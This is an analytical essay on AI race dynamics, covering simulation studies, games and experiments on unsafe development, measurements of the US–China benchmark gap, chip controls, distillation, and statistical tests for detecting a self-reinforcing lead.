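Sytsma answers the remaining objections by saying that the study describes the "direction and strength of competitive pressures" under idealised conditions and was never meant as a forecast. That is a fair reply to anyone who reads the 51 percent as a probability. But Sytsma also calls decisive outcomes "common but not universal", and they are common only among the combinations Sytsma chose to draw from.

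### A comparison that decides its own answer

A smaller study, Kim's *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026), shows the same problem more plainly. It compares passing AI laws earlier with putting them into effect faster. In the model, one S-shaped curve represents the spread of AI and another the coverage of the law, both rising from 0 to 1. Kim defines the burden on society as the area between the curves while AI is ahead.

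Kim took the dates from the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force 1.67 years after the launch of ChatGPT and gave most of its rules another two years to take effect. In the simulation, starting a year earlier reduced the burden by 64.2 percent, while cutting the rollout from two years to one reduced it by 30.3 percent. Kim concludes that starting earlier is about twice as effective as shortening the rollout.

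The model defines the midpoint of the law's coverage as

midpoint = start + rollout ÷ 2

Starting the law one year earlier therefore moves the midpoint by a year, while shortening the rollout by one year moves it by six months. If the law started only six months earlier, Kim's equations would give a reduction of about 33 percent, barely more than the 30 percent from the faster rollout. Almost all of the earlier start's advantage came from moving the midpoint twice as far.

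The original comparison would still be useful to a government that could shorten either stage by a year with the same downsides. But the model doesn't include any downsides to moving faster, and a law passed eight months after ChatGPT appeared might have been worse. Kim cautions that the percentages illustrate a structural trend and are not precise predictions, but the trend itself comes from the definition of the midpoint.

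Sytsma's claim that "timing dominates intensity" has a similar weakness. To say that acting earlier is better than acting more strongly, one has to know how much earlier, or how much more strongly, a government could act with the same resources.

### When developers choose how to behave

Nobody makes decisions in Sytsma's and Kim's models, but in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), 100 simulated developers race in pairs and can change their behaviour. Safe developers work at normal speed and pay for precautions. Unsafe ones work s times as fast but have a probability p of a setback that wipes out their earnings. Some developers are always safe, some always unsafe, and others start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Developers tend to imitate those who earn more, so profitable behaviour spreads.

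If the final prize is close and much larger than the earnings along the way, two conditions determine the outcome:

- When p is above 1 − 1/s, developers are better off if everyone is safe.
- When p is above 1 − 1/(3s), safe behaviour spreads without regulation.

Two unsafe developers share the prize s times sooner than two safe ones, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p. They do as well as the safe pair when s × (1 − p) = 1, which gives the lower threshold. The other threshold is higher because an unsafe developer beats a safe one and takes the whole prize. Over two races, one against each kind of rival, an unsafe developer wins one and a half prizes and a safe developer wins half a prize. Safety therefore spreads only if 3s × (1 − p) is less than 1.

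If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Regulation helps between these thresholds, because all developers would gain from safety but competition pushes them away from it. Above 78 percent, they behave safely without regulation. Below 33 percent, regulation makes them worse off by slowing them down. When the prize is distant, safe behaviour spreads more easily, and Han and colleagues find conditions in which encouraging more risk would increase the developers' welfare.

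These thresholds do not depend on how often the modeller draws each value of p or s, unlike the share of diverging runs in Sytsma's study. They show that the same rule can help in one race and do harm in another. But "welfare" means the developers' earnings. Han and colleagues get the same results when the competitors share the damage from a setback, but harm to everyone else still does not count. Counting it would make regulation worthwhile at much lower risks. In the model, leaving unsafe developers alone is the better policy at a risk of 30 percent, which would be a strange conclusion if the accident could kill people outside the race.

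The developers in the model also start each race tied and ignore how far ahead or behind they are. So the model can explain why competition discourages safety, but not how the size of a lead affects safety.

### Races between volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned this kind of race into an online game for pairs of paid volunteers. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned more immediately. But a player who won or tied could lose everything, with a probability that rose with their share of unsafe choices to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Of 471 people recruited, 340 finished.

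Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Players played no more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The finding in the title came from exploring the data afterwards.

The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. Among players who had just chosen safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if their rival had just made one. When both had chosen safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead, so players who were behind took more risks.

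The evidence for an effect of falling behind is thin. The effect was barely statistically significant in the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant when players' first choices were left out (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the relationship was reversed, and those further ahead were slightly more likely to make another. The imitation effect was weaker, and only borderline significant, in the type of analysis registered in advance.

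Unsafe choices also moved players ahead, so habitual risk-takers would tend to be in front. This makes it hard to tell whether being ahead affects how people play or whether people who play that way are more likely to get ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their results do not establish causes.

A later version of the evolutionary model has four strategies, including one that begins unsafely and then copies the rival. It reproduces the general differences between the risk levels, but this does not support the claim about falling behind, because none of the strategies responds to who is ahead.

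The leads in the game were also small. Even a player who was always unsafe could get only 50 percent further than one who was always safe, and neither could learn from the other or use its lead to move faster. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how close rivals react to each other than about how a follower reacts to a fivefold lead. It may be most valuable for showing that more people than its designers expected began unsafely and then responded to their rival. Running more simulations with the original strategies could not have revealed this.

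### Games with governments and companies

Larger games let players make moves that no modeller thought to include. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, held between 2020 and 2024. Teams represent the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies from both countries. In each two-year turn, a team divides up its research effort and chooses up to two other actions, some of which it can keep secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often using dice.

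In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from completing the most advanced AI. Neither of Sytsma's policies includes such an attack. Disrupting the supply of chips usually slowed AI without stopping it, and made relations between the two sides worse. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, somebody often broke it. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, though the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game.

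These results bear on the argument that a longer lead gives a leader time to be careful. The leader might not use that time, and a follower might attack before it ran out. The results are only suggestive, however, because of how the game works. Its designers set it up so that companies cause problems faster than governments can respond unless the governments act early. The facilitator decides how much a blockade slows research. A team can also break an agreement on the last turn without facing the consequences a real government would.

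The three facilitators designed the game, ran the sessions and wrote the paper, and they say their views may have influenced the games. They had filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games, so their account of the others depends largely on memory, and the paper gives no number for "quite a few games". Many players already worked on AI or were training to do so. Players at the conferences came from the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common.

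Simulation games are good for discovering possible moves. One well-documented game in which the follower attacks is enough to show that a model without attacks leaves out something people might do. Estimating how often governments would attack would take a very different kind of study.

### Models for exploring and models for predicting

*Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1993) distinguishes two uses of models that people often confuse. One combines what is known about a system to predict what it will do. The other, exploratory modelling, uses computer experiments to help people reason about a system that is too uncertain to predict. The idea also appears in an earlier army-sponsored RAND note, *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992).

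Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Bankes later helped develop this idea into a method for choosing policies. Analysts look for a policy that does acceptably well in many possible futures, then look for the conditions in which it fails. *Robust policy analysis for complex open systems* recommends doing both because the usual methods start from an agreed model, goals and probabilities, which are often missing.

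Sytsma's wide ranges suit exploration, and the study is more convincing when read as exploratory. Its useful results are conditional, such as the finding that containment does little if hardware is already scarce. A reader can accept that this follows from the model without accepting any view about how likely an explosion is.

The 82 runs that reached the hundredfold mark without an explosion are a narrow basis for estimating a success rate, but even one such run would show that the model can produce a hundredfold lead without an explosion. Whether the real economy can do so depends on how well the equations describe it.

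A percentage of runs is informative only if there is reason to think the mix of runs resembles the mix of possible futures. Sytsma does not give such a reason or claim to have one. Gan's estimates of how long a leader could pause have a related weakness because they are fitted to forecasters' judgments rather than observations.

### Can anyone validate such a model?

Agreement with past events would give a simulation only limited support. In 1994, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, with Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz, argued that nobody can prove a computer model of a natural system to be true, because influences from outside the model can always affect the system. A model may match the observations because two of its errors cancel out, and a quite different model may match them equally well. Good predictions can therefore support a model but never fully confirm it. Oreskes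 and colleagues were writing about the earth sciences, but economies are at least as open to outside influences as the systems they discussed.

Sytsma's cases show why this matters for policy. The flywheel and the intelligence explosion widen the gap at nearly the same speed, so someone who saw only both sides' incomes could easily confuse them. Yet strong denial works far better against the flywheel than against the intelligence explosion. A model could therefore fit the whole history of a lead and still be a poor guide to reducing it.

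Researchers can nevertheless test parts of these models. They could estimate the coefficients from the first half of an earlier technological rivalry, such as the one in semiconductors, and use them to predict the second half. They should compare the results with those of a much simpler rule, such as that every lead shrinks by the same proportion each year. If Sytsma's equations could not predict the chip rivalry better than that rule, there would be less reason to trust them for AI. Success would support the way the equations describe copying and investment, but not the values for AI that improves itself, which no earlier rivalry can supply.

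The policy test would need less new evidence. Sytsma could restart every competition in which the leader becomes five times richer, including those in which the lead would have shrunk, and give the policy a cost. Separate results for each level of λx, β and ρ would let readers apply their own beliefs about these parameters. The test would be harder if the leader replaced whatever the follower withholds, or if feedback faded.

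The most useful change to the experiment on falling behind would be to give one randomly chosen player in each pair a head start. Position would then not depend on the players' earlier choices, so any difference in behaviour would be an effect of the lead. Varying the head start from one step to ten would show whether followers take more risks as the gap widens or eventually give up. Researchers could do the same with role-playing games by repeating a single scenario with different starting gaps and asking people who had not designed the game to judge the outcomes. A few dozen such games would give better evidence about how the size of a lead changes behaviour than thousands more simulations in which nobody can respond to the lead.

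## Are the gaps between AI developers widening now?

The gap in test scores between the best American and Chinese models grew in the first half of 2026, shrank in July and probably grew again in the autumn. Measured in months, the gap was about the same in mid-2026 as six months earlier. These measurements can show whether leads have begun to grow and which of the feedbacks in Sytsma's model are already operating, but they do not test the model directly, because it describes the incomes of economic blocs whose AI can do any job.

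### The American lead over China

In the spring of 2026, American and Chinese models seemed almost level. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index as finding that they "have traded the lead multiple times since early 2025", and gives the American lead in March as 2.7 percent. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* put the Chinese lag at up to nine months. The two figures come from different kinds of measurement, and the second is partly guesswork, so they do not show that the lead grew from almost nothing to nine months in half a year.

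Epoch AI has a longer and more consistent series, with a score and a release date for each model up to the middle of August 2026. From these one can calculate, for any day, how many points the best Chinese model was behind the best American one, and how long it had been since an American model first reached the Chinese score. The averages are:

| Period | Gap (points) | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
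| January to June 2025 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| July to December 2025 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| January to June 2026 | 8.9 | 6.6 |
| 1 July to 13 August 2026 | 6.4 | 5.5 |

Epoch AI's own average of seven months is longer mainly because it goes back to 2023 and includes a lag that reached 14 months in May 2024.

In early 2026 the gap in points grew by more than half, while the lag in time grew by less than three weeks. The American side had sped up, so a follower that stayed six months behind would trail by more points. The best American score rose by about 11 points a year between OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5, and by about 15 points a year from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026.

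The averages hide large swings in the gap. It was 3 points after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, 7 points after OpenAI released o3 in April, and less than 3 again in late July. By 23 April 2026 it was almost 11. Then Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, cut it from 9 points to 5 in one day in July. The trend therefore depends on the dates chosen. The lead appears to have nearly quadrupled between July 2025 and April 2026, then halved by July 2026. The scores are also uncertain, and the 90 percent ranges for Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 just overlap.

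### Why estimates of the same gap disagree

The size of the measured gap depends heavily on the tests. In the spring of 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro eight months behind, but the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report implied a lag of only about two months. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. A test that both models have nearly mastered cannot show a gap, so an average that includes many such tests makes the models look closer than they are. A developer may also have prepared its model for well-known tests, which is harder to do with unpublished ones.

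The choice of model can affect the estimated gap as much. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 four days before V4 Pro appeared. It scores 151.0 on Epoch AI's index against 149.2 for V4 Pro, a difference well within the margin of error. But GPT-5 had passed 149.2 in August 2025, while no American model passed 151.0 until Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November. By this measure, V4 Pro was eight and a half months behind and Kimi K2.6 only five. The top American score rises in steps, so a small difference between two Chinese models' scores can change their estimated lag by months.

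The measured gap also depends on which American model is used for comparison. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests published by Kimi's developer, Moonshot, but beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

Kimi K3 also shows that the size of a gap, and even who leads, can depend on the subject. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, it was the first Chinese model to reach the top of Arena's coding leaderboard. A week after its release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind at hacking. On 41 tasks that involved a known flaw in web browser software, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached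 step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models got past step 28.

The evidence is mixed on whether open-weight models are falling further behind closed ones in hacking. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 were six to ten months behind. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) similarly places the model level with an American one from February 2026 in hacking and with one from December 2025 overall. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag of six to seven months for its successor, GLM-5.3. That figure comes from Epoch AI's tests, so the longer lag may reflect the change of tests more than a widening gap.

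#### A score that fell by 13 points

The clearest sign of a wider gap in late 2026 comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into an "Intelligence Index". Tom's Hardware reports that in November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. But in August, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* had listed another Chinese model at 60.

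Artificial Analysis changed its method between August and November, so the 13-point difference between the gaps it reported in those months does not measure how much further Chinese AI fell behind. The August version already included a test named Omniscience, which measures how often a model makes things up, so its addition cannot explain the drop. Tom's Hardware had suggested that Chinese models lost ground on newly added tests, and gave Omniscience as an example. Rescoring the August models by the November method would show how much of the 18-point gap is new.

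The nine-month lag has a weaker basis. Tom's Hardware starts from an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September. It then assumes that chip controls and measures against distillation will widen the gap. In support, it cites a gap of six to seven months "in intelligence" from Epoch AI, but this is Barry's figure for hacking alone. The American lead probably grew in the autumn, though by an unknown amount, because Anthropic had just released a stronger model and Chinese developers had not yet responded.

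The figures for near parity also have problems. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) describes the gap falling from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023 to 2.7 percent, but the range in percentage points and the single percentage probably don't measure the same thing. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3 percent, "the lowest on record", though Stanford's figure from March was lower. The 3 percent may be Stanford's 2.7 percent rounded up.

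Even respectable indices can differ on whether the gap is widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that in May, CAISI's chart showed the gap widening while Artificial Analysis's showed it roughly constant. Old scores can also change when new results arrive. DeepSeek's V3.2 model scored 144.6 in Epoch AI's December 2025 data and 146.5 in the following September's, a difference equal to about a month and a half of progress at the American pace. A change of a month or two in the gap, in either direction, is therefore too small to take seriously.

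### Among the leading American developers

Within the United States, the leading developer changed. The table shows each developer's best score on Epoch AI's index by mid-August of each year.

| Developer | August 2025 | August 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 150.0 | 161.7 | 12 |
| xAI | 146.9 | 156.2 | 9 |
| Google | 145.8 | 157.1 | 11 |
| Best Chinese developer | 144.8 (Alibaba) | 157.3 (Moonshot) | 13 |
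| Anthropic | 144.4 | 162.5 | 18 |
| Meta | 133.0 | 155.2 | 22 |

In 2025 OpenAI was 3 points ahead of everyone else, and Anthropic was fourth of the five American companies. A year later OpenAI's lead was gone, and Anthropic was ahead of it by less than a point, which is too little to show which company was better. Meta, which had been furthest behind, gained the most.

Two companies show some sign of breaking away from the rest. The gap between the first- and third-place American companies grew from about 4 points to about 5, and Moonshot scored higher than Google, xAI or Meta. Release dates may explain part of this. Google's best score in August 2026 came from one of its smaller "Flash" models, and the company had not released a larger "Pro" model since February. By November, according to Tom's Hardware, Google and Meta were both ahead of the best Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's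 index.

The race between the two leaders is so close that either would lose first place to the other within weeks of stopping alone.

### Between closed and open models

The gap between closed models and those that anyone can download grew a little. Epoch AI found that downloadable models lagged by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and by four months in the first five months of 2026. That one-month increase is smaller than the two-month change in the estimate under a stricter rule for catching up. Kimi K3, which Moonshot planned to make downloadable within two weeks of launch, then narrowed the gap in points from an average of 8 to about 5.

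So far the gap between open and closed models has been almost the same as the gap between China and the United States, because most leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. That may change. Alibaba offers its large Qwen 4 model only through its own service, while the American company Thinking Machines has released a small open model that scores as high as a comparable Alibaba model released several months earlier. If the best Chinese models become closed, the gap between open and closed models could widen even while China catches up. American developers would also be able to learn less from Chinese methods, so diffusion from China to the United States would slow too.

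### Between internal and public models

The gap between the models a company sells and those its own staff use matters most for research, and it is the gap outsiders know least about. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 offers some rare evidence because it includes Mythos Preview, a model to which Anthropic had restricted access. The table compares Mythos Preview with two public American models and the Chinese GLM-5.2.

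| Test | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on a browser component (ExploitBench) | 57% | 38% | 41% | 21% |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 66% | 48% | 71% | 39% |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | 80% | 61% | 78% | 42% |
| Science olympiad problems (FrontierScience) | 83% | 80% | 79% | 75% |

Mythos Preview was well ahead of Anthropic's public model in hacking and programming, but only slightly ahead in science. GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, nearly matched Mythos Preview at rewriting programs and did better on the hacking puzzles. So a restricted model is not always far ahead of what competitors sell. But Anthropic let the government test Mythos Preview, and a company's newest internal model may be stronger than the one it shares for testing.

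The publicly visible trend also depends on how long companies hold back finished models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article about the Chinese laboratories, estimates that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Suppose American companies finish a model eight months before their Chinese competitors match it, and release it after three months. Outsiders then see a lag of five months. If the Americans start waiting five months, the visible lag falls to three, even though the actual gap is still eight.

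ChinaTalk's allowance of two extra months for unreleased models is the article author's own estimate. The lag dipped from 6.6 months to 5.5 in the summer of 2026. That dip is smaller than the allowance, so a modest change in release habits could have produced it. The opposite change could make a lead seem to grow.

### Which feedbacks are operating?

#### AI that speeds up AI research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have all said their own models speed up their research, as The Decoder noted in May 2026. If the leader and its followers benefit equally, everyone advances faster and the lag stays the same. This speedup widens the gap only if the leader gains more from its better models than followers gain from theirs. Nobody seems to have measured that difference.

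The available evidence is about the leading developers. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of how much AI helps research is below the level at which they expect acceleration to sustain itself. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts, mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Such an estimate can show that the feedback has begun there, but showing that the laboratory's lead is self-reinforcing would require a similar estimate for a competitor.

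Public test scores do not show an acceleration within the past two years. On Epoch AI's index, the best models' scores have risen along a straight line since September 2024. Claude Fable 5 was half a point above that line in June 2026. No better model had been released by mid-August, so the best score was then 2 points below the line. Both deviations are ordinary. Progress might still be accelerating in models that developers have not released, and faster research might take some time to produce a better model.

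#### Money that buys computing power

This feedback should widen the American lead, and the investment behind it is large. The Next Web, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. These figures leave out state funding, which is probably a larger part of the Chinese total, and most private investment does not go to the few companies that train the most capable models. Even so, the American lead is strikingly small for so much spending. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the same index counted 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones, and the best Chinese models are about half a year behind. Either additional spending brings rapidly diminishing returns or much of what it pays for leaks to competitors.

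Followers can also raise money from investors, who may back them as readily as a leader, instead of relying on reinvested revenue. Z.ai's revenue was only $105 million in 2025, though it had doubled every year since 2022. According to CAISI, the stock market valued the company at $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 and at $65 billion by mid-July, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue. As long as investors are this optimistic, a follower with little revenue can pay for a lot of computing power, though it may be unable to buy the chips.

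Researchers would need to know two things to measure the feedback itself: how much of each additional dollar of revenue a developer spends on computing power, and how much its models improve as a result. Neither figure is public for enough companies to compare leaders with followers.

#### Learning from use

A company with more users sees more of what its models get wrong. This information has probably become more important, because developers now do much more of their training after a model has learned to predict text. Qian cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that this later stage took about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would take 55 percent by late 2026. The first stage's share would fall from 67 percent to 7 percent over the same period.

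But the later stage does not have to rely on customers. Developers also buy specialised data and practice environments, in which a model attempts tasks and a program checks the results. The sellers may offer these to any developer. Information from users also does not always stay with the company that serves them. In China, resellers offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and according to ChinaTalk, some sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data. The electronics company Xiaomi has collected its customers' coding sessions in a similar way.

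When a Chinese developer's open model runs on other people's computers, the developer gains users but doesn't necessarily learn from them. Learning from use probably favours the American leaders for now, but no one has measured β, the coefficient that represents it in Sytsma's model.

#### Distillation

Diffusion narrows the gaps, and attempts at it, at least, can be observed. Of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies in February 2026, about 13 million came from MiniMax, which concentrated on programming by AI agents. In September, Alibaba ran a campaign of 151 million exchanges, over nine times the total of the three earlier campaigns. It targeted software engineering and long tasks.

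These counts show how much Chinese developers wanted the data, but not how much it helped them. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation is worth six and a half months, based partly on experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's outputs. ChinaTalk describes such evidence as scarce.

Interconnects doubts that distillation explains the latest Chinese models. Z.ai attributes GLM-5.3's improvement to more practice environments, more varied tasks and more computing power spent on training. A developer cannot get those environments, or the system that runs thousands of them at once, by copying another model's answers. Z.ai's account is plausible, though the company has an obvious interest in it. Both explanations could also be true, since a laboratory might train first on code written by an American model and then have its own model practise. Distillation would then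 save time but would not be enough on its own.

If Chinese progress depends on copying, better defences against it will widen the gap within months. If it depends mainly on practice and computing power, those defences will have little effect, and the size of the gap will depend on chips.

### What have chip controls and distillation defences done?

Reports from late 2026 suggest that both are starting to hurt Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, writes that Z.ai reportedly postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips after the United States tightened its rules on renting them to Chinese customers. Bloomberg reported that data centres elsewhere in Asia now have spare capacity, as one would expect if a large group of customers had left. Rented chips were a substantial part of Chinese developers' computing power, and the estimate that leading American laboratories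 have 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones already includes what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad.

Chinese chips are a poor substitute so far. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion of the simplest AI calculations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200. The Huawei chip also has half the memory and moves data about a fifth as fast. When the speed of moving data is the main limit, as it often is when answering users, the gap is therefore closer to fivefold than 25-fold. DeepSeek is still adapting its software to Huawei's chips, which takes time now but would leave it less exposed to later controls.

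A shortage of chips may also drive researchers away from Chinese laboratories. Qian argues that it leaves them less free to try new ideas, and that these laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic. If the shortage does drive researchers away, counting chips alone understates the effect of export controls.

The early results of the distillation defences, including Anthropic's figures, come from the companies that built them. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning has fallen from 54 percent to less than 1 percent. But researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and models trained on the reconstructions improved greatly. According to Tom's Hardware, The Information reported in November that DeepSeek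 was struggling with the new obstacles.

It is too soon to see the effect of either policy clearly in the scores. Years of controls on chip sales did not prevent Kimi K3 or the strong models that Alibaba and DeepSeek released in the following month. The rules on renting and the stronger defences came later, and a model released in November may have been mostly trained before they took effect. The gap could also have widened because Anthropic had released a new model, which Chinese developers had had little time to respond to, or because Artificial Analysis had changed its method.

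If chips are the main problem, Chinese laboratories should fall behind in everything that requires large training runs, and those with better access to hardware should lag less. If the distillation defences are the cause, the laboratories should fall behind most in subjects where hidden reasoning was most valuable, such as mathematics, and less in programming, where a model's code and actions remain visible. Scores by subject for the models of early 2027 could begin to distinguish these explanations.

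### Larger gaps, longer lags or compounding?

A gap in scores can grow even when the lead does not reinforce itself. Most of the change in early 2026 was of this kind, because American progress was faster while the lag hardly changed.

The gap between the best American and Chinese scores on Epoch AI's index did not widen over the year to mid-August 2026. Both scores rose by about 12.5 points, leaving the gap at 5.2 points. The result depends on the end date, since the same calculation up to April would have shown the American lead growing. But a single release then erased that growth, which should have been hard if the lead had really been growing for a year.

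To compound, a lead must also grow faster as it gets larger. The average gap rose from 5.6 points in the second half of 2025 to 8.9 in the first half of 2026. If it had kept growing by the same proportion, it would have averaged about 14 points in the second half of 2026, but it averaged 6.4 in the first six weeks. The public record up to August therefore does not show a self-reinforcing lead, though the gap could still change later in the year, and public scores would miss a lead that was compounding inside a laboratory.

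If Artificial Analysis rescored its older models in the autumn and found that the gap had doubled since August, that would be good evidence of a growing lead, but the cause could be American chip controls. A lead that grows because the follower has lost its supply of chips will stop growing if the follower finds another supply, whereas a compounding lead would continue to grow. China's best response would differ between the two cases, and so would the value to the United States of keeping the controls.

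## Can a shift from catching up to pulling away be detected early?

Public test scores up to August 2026 do not show a self-reinforcing lead, but such a lead could begin well before it appeared in them. Sytsma therefore advises governments to watch for a shift from catching up to pulling away, as well as for capability milestones such as the first model to pass a particular test. They would need to know which feedback loops are active and whether they are getting stronger. Sytsma suggests monitoring how fast each side is expanding its use of AI, how heavily it is investing in hardware, and how much its models improve through use.

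The study does not test whether anyone could detect a shift from these indicators. Its simulations are poorly suited to such a test because each run keeps the same coefficients for 20 years, so the feedback changes only when hardware becomes scarce or stops being scarce. In the "stable gap" case, the lead grows while hardware is ample and then slowly shrinks. An observer who measured only the early growth would wrongly conclude that the leader was pulling away.

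Ecologists and economists have worked on similar problems for decades. They have tests for slower recovery from disturbances, explosive growth, and breaks in the usual pattern. AI researchers have also proposed measuring the feedback directly.

### Slower recovery

Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) describes the symptoms of this effect, which is called critical slowing down. In one example, a simulated animal population is harvested. When harvesting increases from a light level to one near the tipping point, the correlation between the population's size at one moment and the next rises from 0.76 to 0.90, and its fluctuations become almost six times as large.

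The same reasoning can be applied to a gap between developers. Suppose that the gap returns to its normal size at a rate k per year, and that a new disturbance arrives every Δt years. Then

next deviation = a × current deviation + new disturbance, where a = e^(−k × Δt)

and in the long run

variance of the deviations = variance of the disturbances ÷ (1 − a²)

As recovery slows, k falls towards zero, the persistence a (autocorrelation) rises towards 1, and the variance grows without limit. Analysts remove the long-term trend from their data, calculate autocorrelation and variance over a moving time window, and check whether both are rising.

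Sytsma's equations have a threshold of this kind. If diffusion gradually weakened toward the point where leads no longer shrink, the follower would recover from disturbances more and more slowly. A strong American release is one such disturbance, and analysts could time how long Chinese developers take to bring the gap back to its usual size. If each recovery took longer than the last, that would be a warning that the threshold might be near.

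The method assumes that the disturbances stay about the same size. When progress on Epoch AI's index sped up from 6 to 14 points a year, the gap in points could swing more widely even if diffusion was as strong as before. An increase in variance would then be a false alarm.

Variance also responds slowly. Suppose the time a gap takes to halve suddenly rises from five years to 20. The typical fluctuation would eventually double, but after five years it would be only about 36 percent larger.

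### Explosive growth

Economists who study asset bubbles want to know whether a price has begun to feed on its own rise. In its simplest form, their test fits the equation

change in the gap = constant + b × previous gap + noise

If b is negative, the gap tends to return to a normal level. If b is zero, the gap wanders. If b is positive, a larger gap grows faster. A compounding lead would produce a positive b.

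Phillips, Shi and Yu (2011), in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles*, repeat the test on many stretches of the data and look for the strongest evidence that b is positive. An older version always starts from the first observation and lengthens the stretch step by step. The older version dates the first bubble reliably but not later ones, as Baum and Otero (2020) explain in *Unit root tests for explosive behaviour*, so the newer version also varies the starting point. In American share prices from January 1871 to December 2010, the newer version identified many historical booms and crashes, while the older one identified only two.

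The tests can run as new data arrive, and Phillips and colleagues describe such tests in their published article as useful alerts for central banks. But the tests detect explosive growth only after it has begun, and they work better with long records. The share-price data cover 1,680 months, whereas five years of quarterly AI scores provide 20 observations.

The result can depend on how analysts express the gap. In the earlier example of incomes that grow by 8 and 5 percent a year, the ratio between them grows by about 3 percent a year, which counts as explosive, but the log gap grows by the same amount each year, which does not. The log gap is right here because the lead is not speeding up its own growth. Gaps in test points can mislead in a similar way when progress accelerates.

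### Breaks and hidden regimes

A CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small departures from normal and triggers an alarm when the total reaches a set threshold. Suppose a gap normally averages 6 points and the threshold is 8. Each quarter, an analyst subtracts 7 from the gap and adds the result to a running total, which is reset to zero if it turns negative. If the gap moves to 9 points and stays there, the total rises by 2 each quarter and triggers the alarm after a year.

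A single quarter at 11 points would not set it off, but two in a row would, even if one unusually good model caused both. Raising the alarm level reduces such errors but also delays the detection of real shifts. The 2012 version of *Testing for Multiple Bubbles* reports that a CUSUM procedure found far fewer episodes in the share-price data than the newer bubble test did. The CUSUM procedure may have missed bubbles or raised fewer false alarms, but nobody can tell which because there is no definitive list of past bubbles to check it against.

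In a regime-switching model, the regime is hidden and analysts must infer it. *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (Hamilton, 1989) models an economy that moves between regimes with different growth rates, with a certain probability for each move. The analyst sees only the economy's output and estimates how likely each regime is at each date. Hamilton applied the model to American output after the Second World War and found repeated shifts from growth to decline. He estimated that a typical recession permanently lowered output by about 3 percent.

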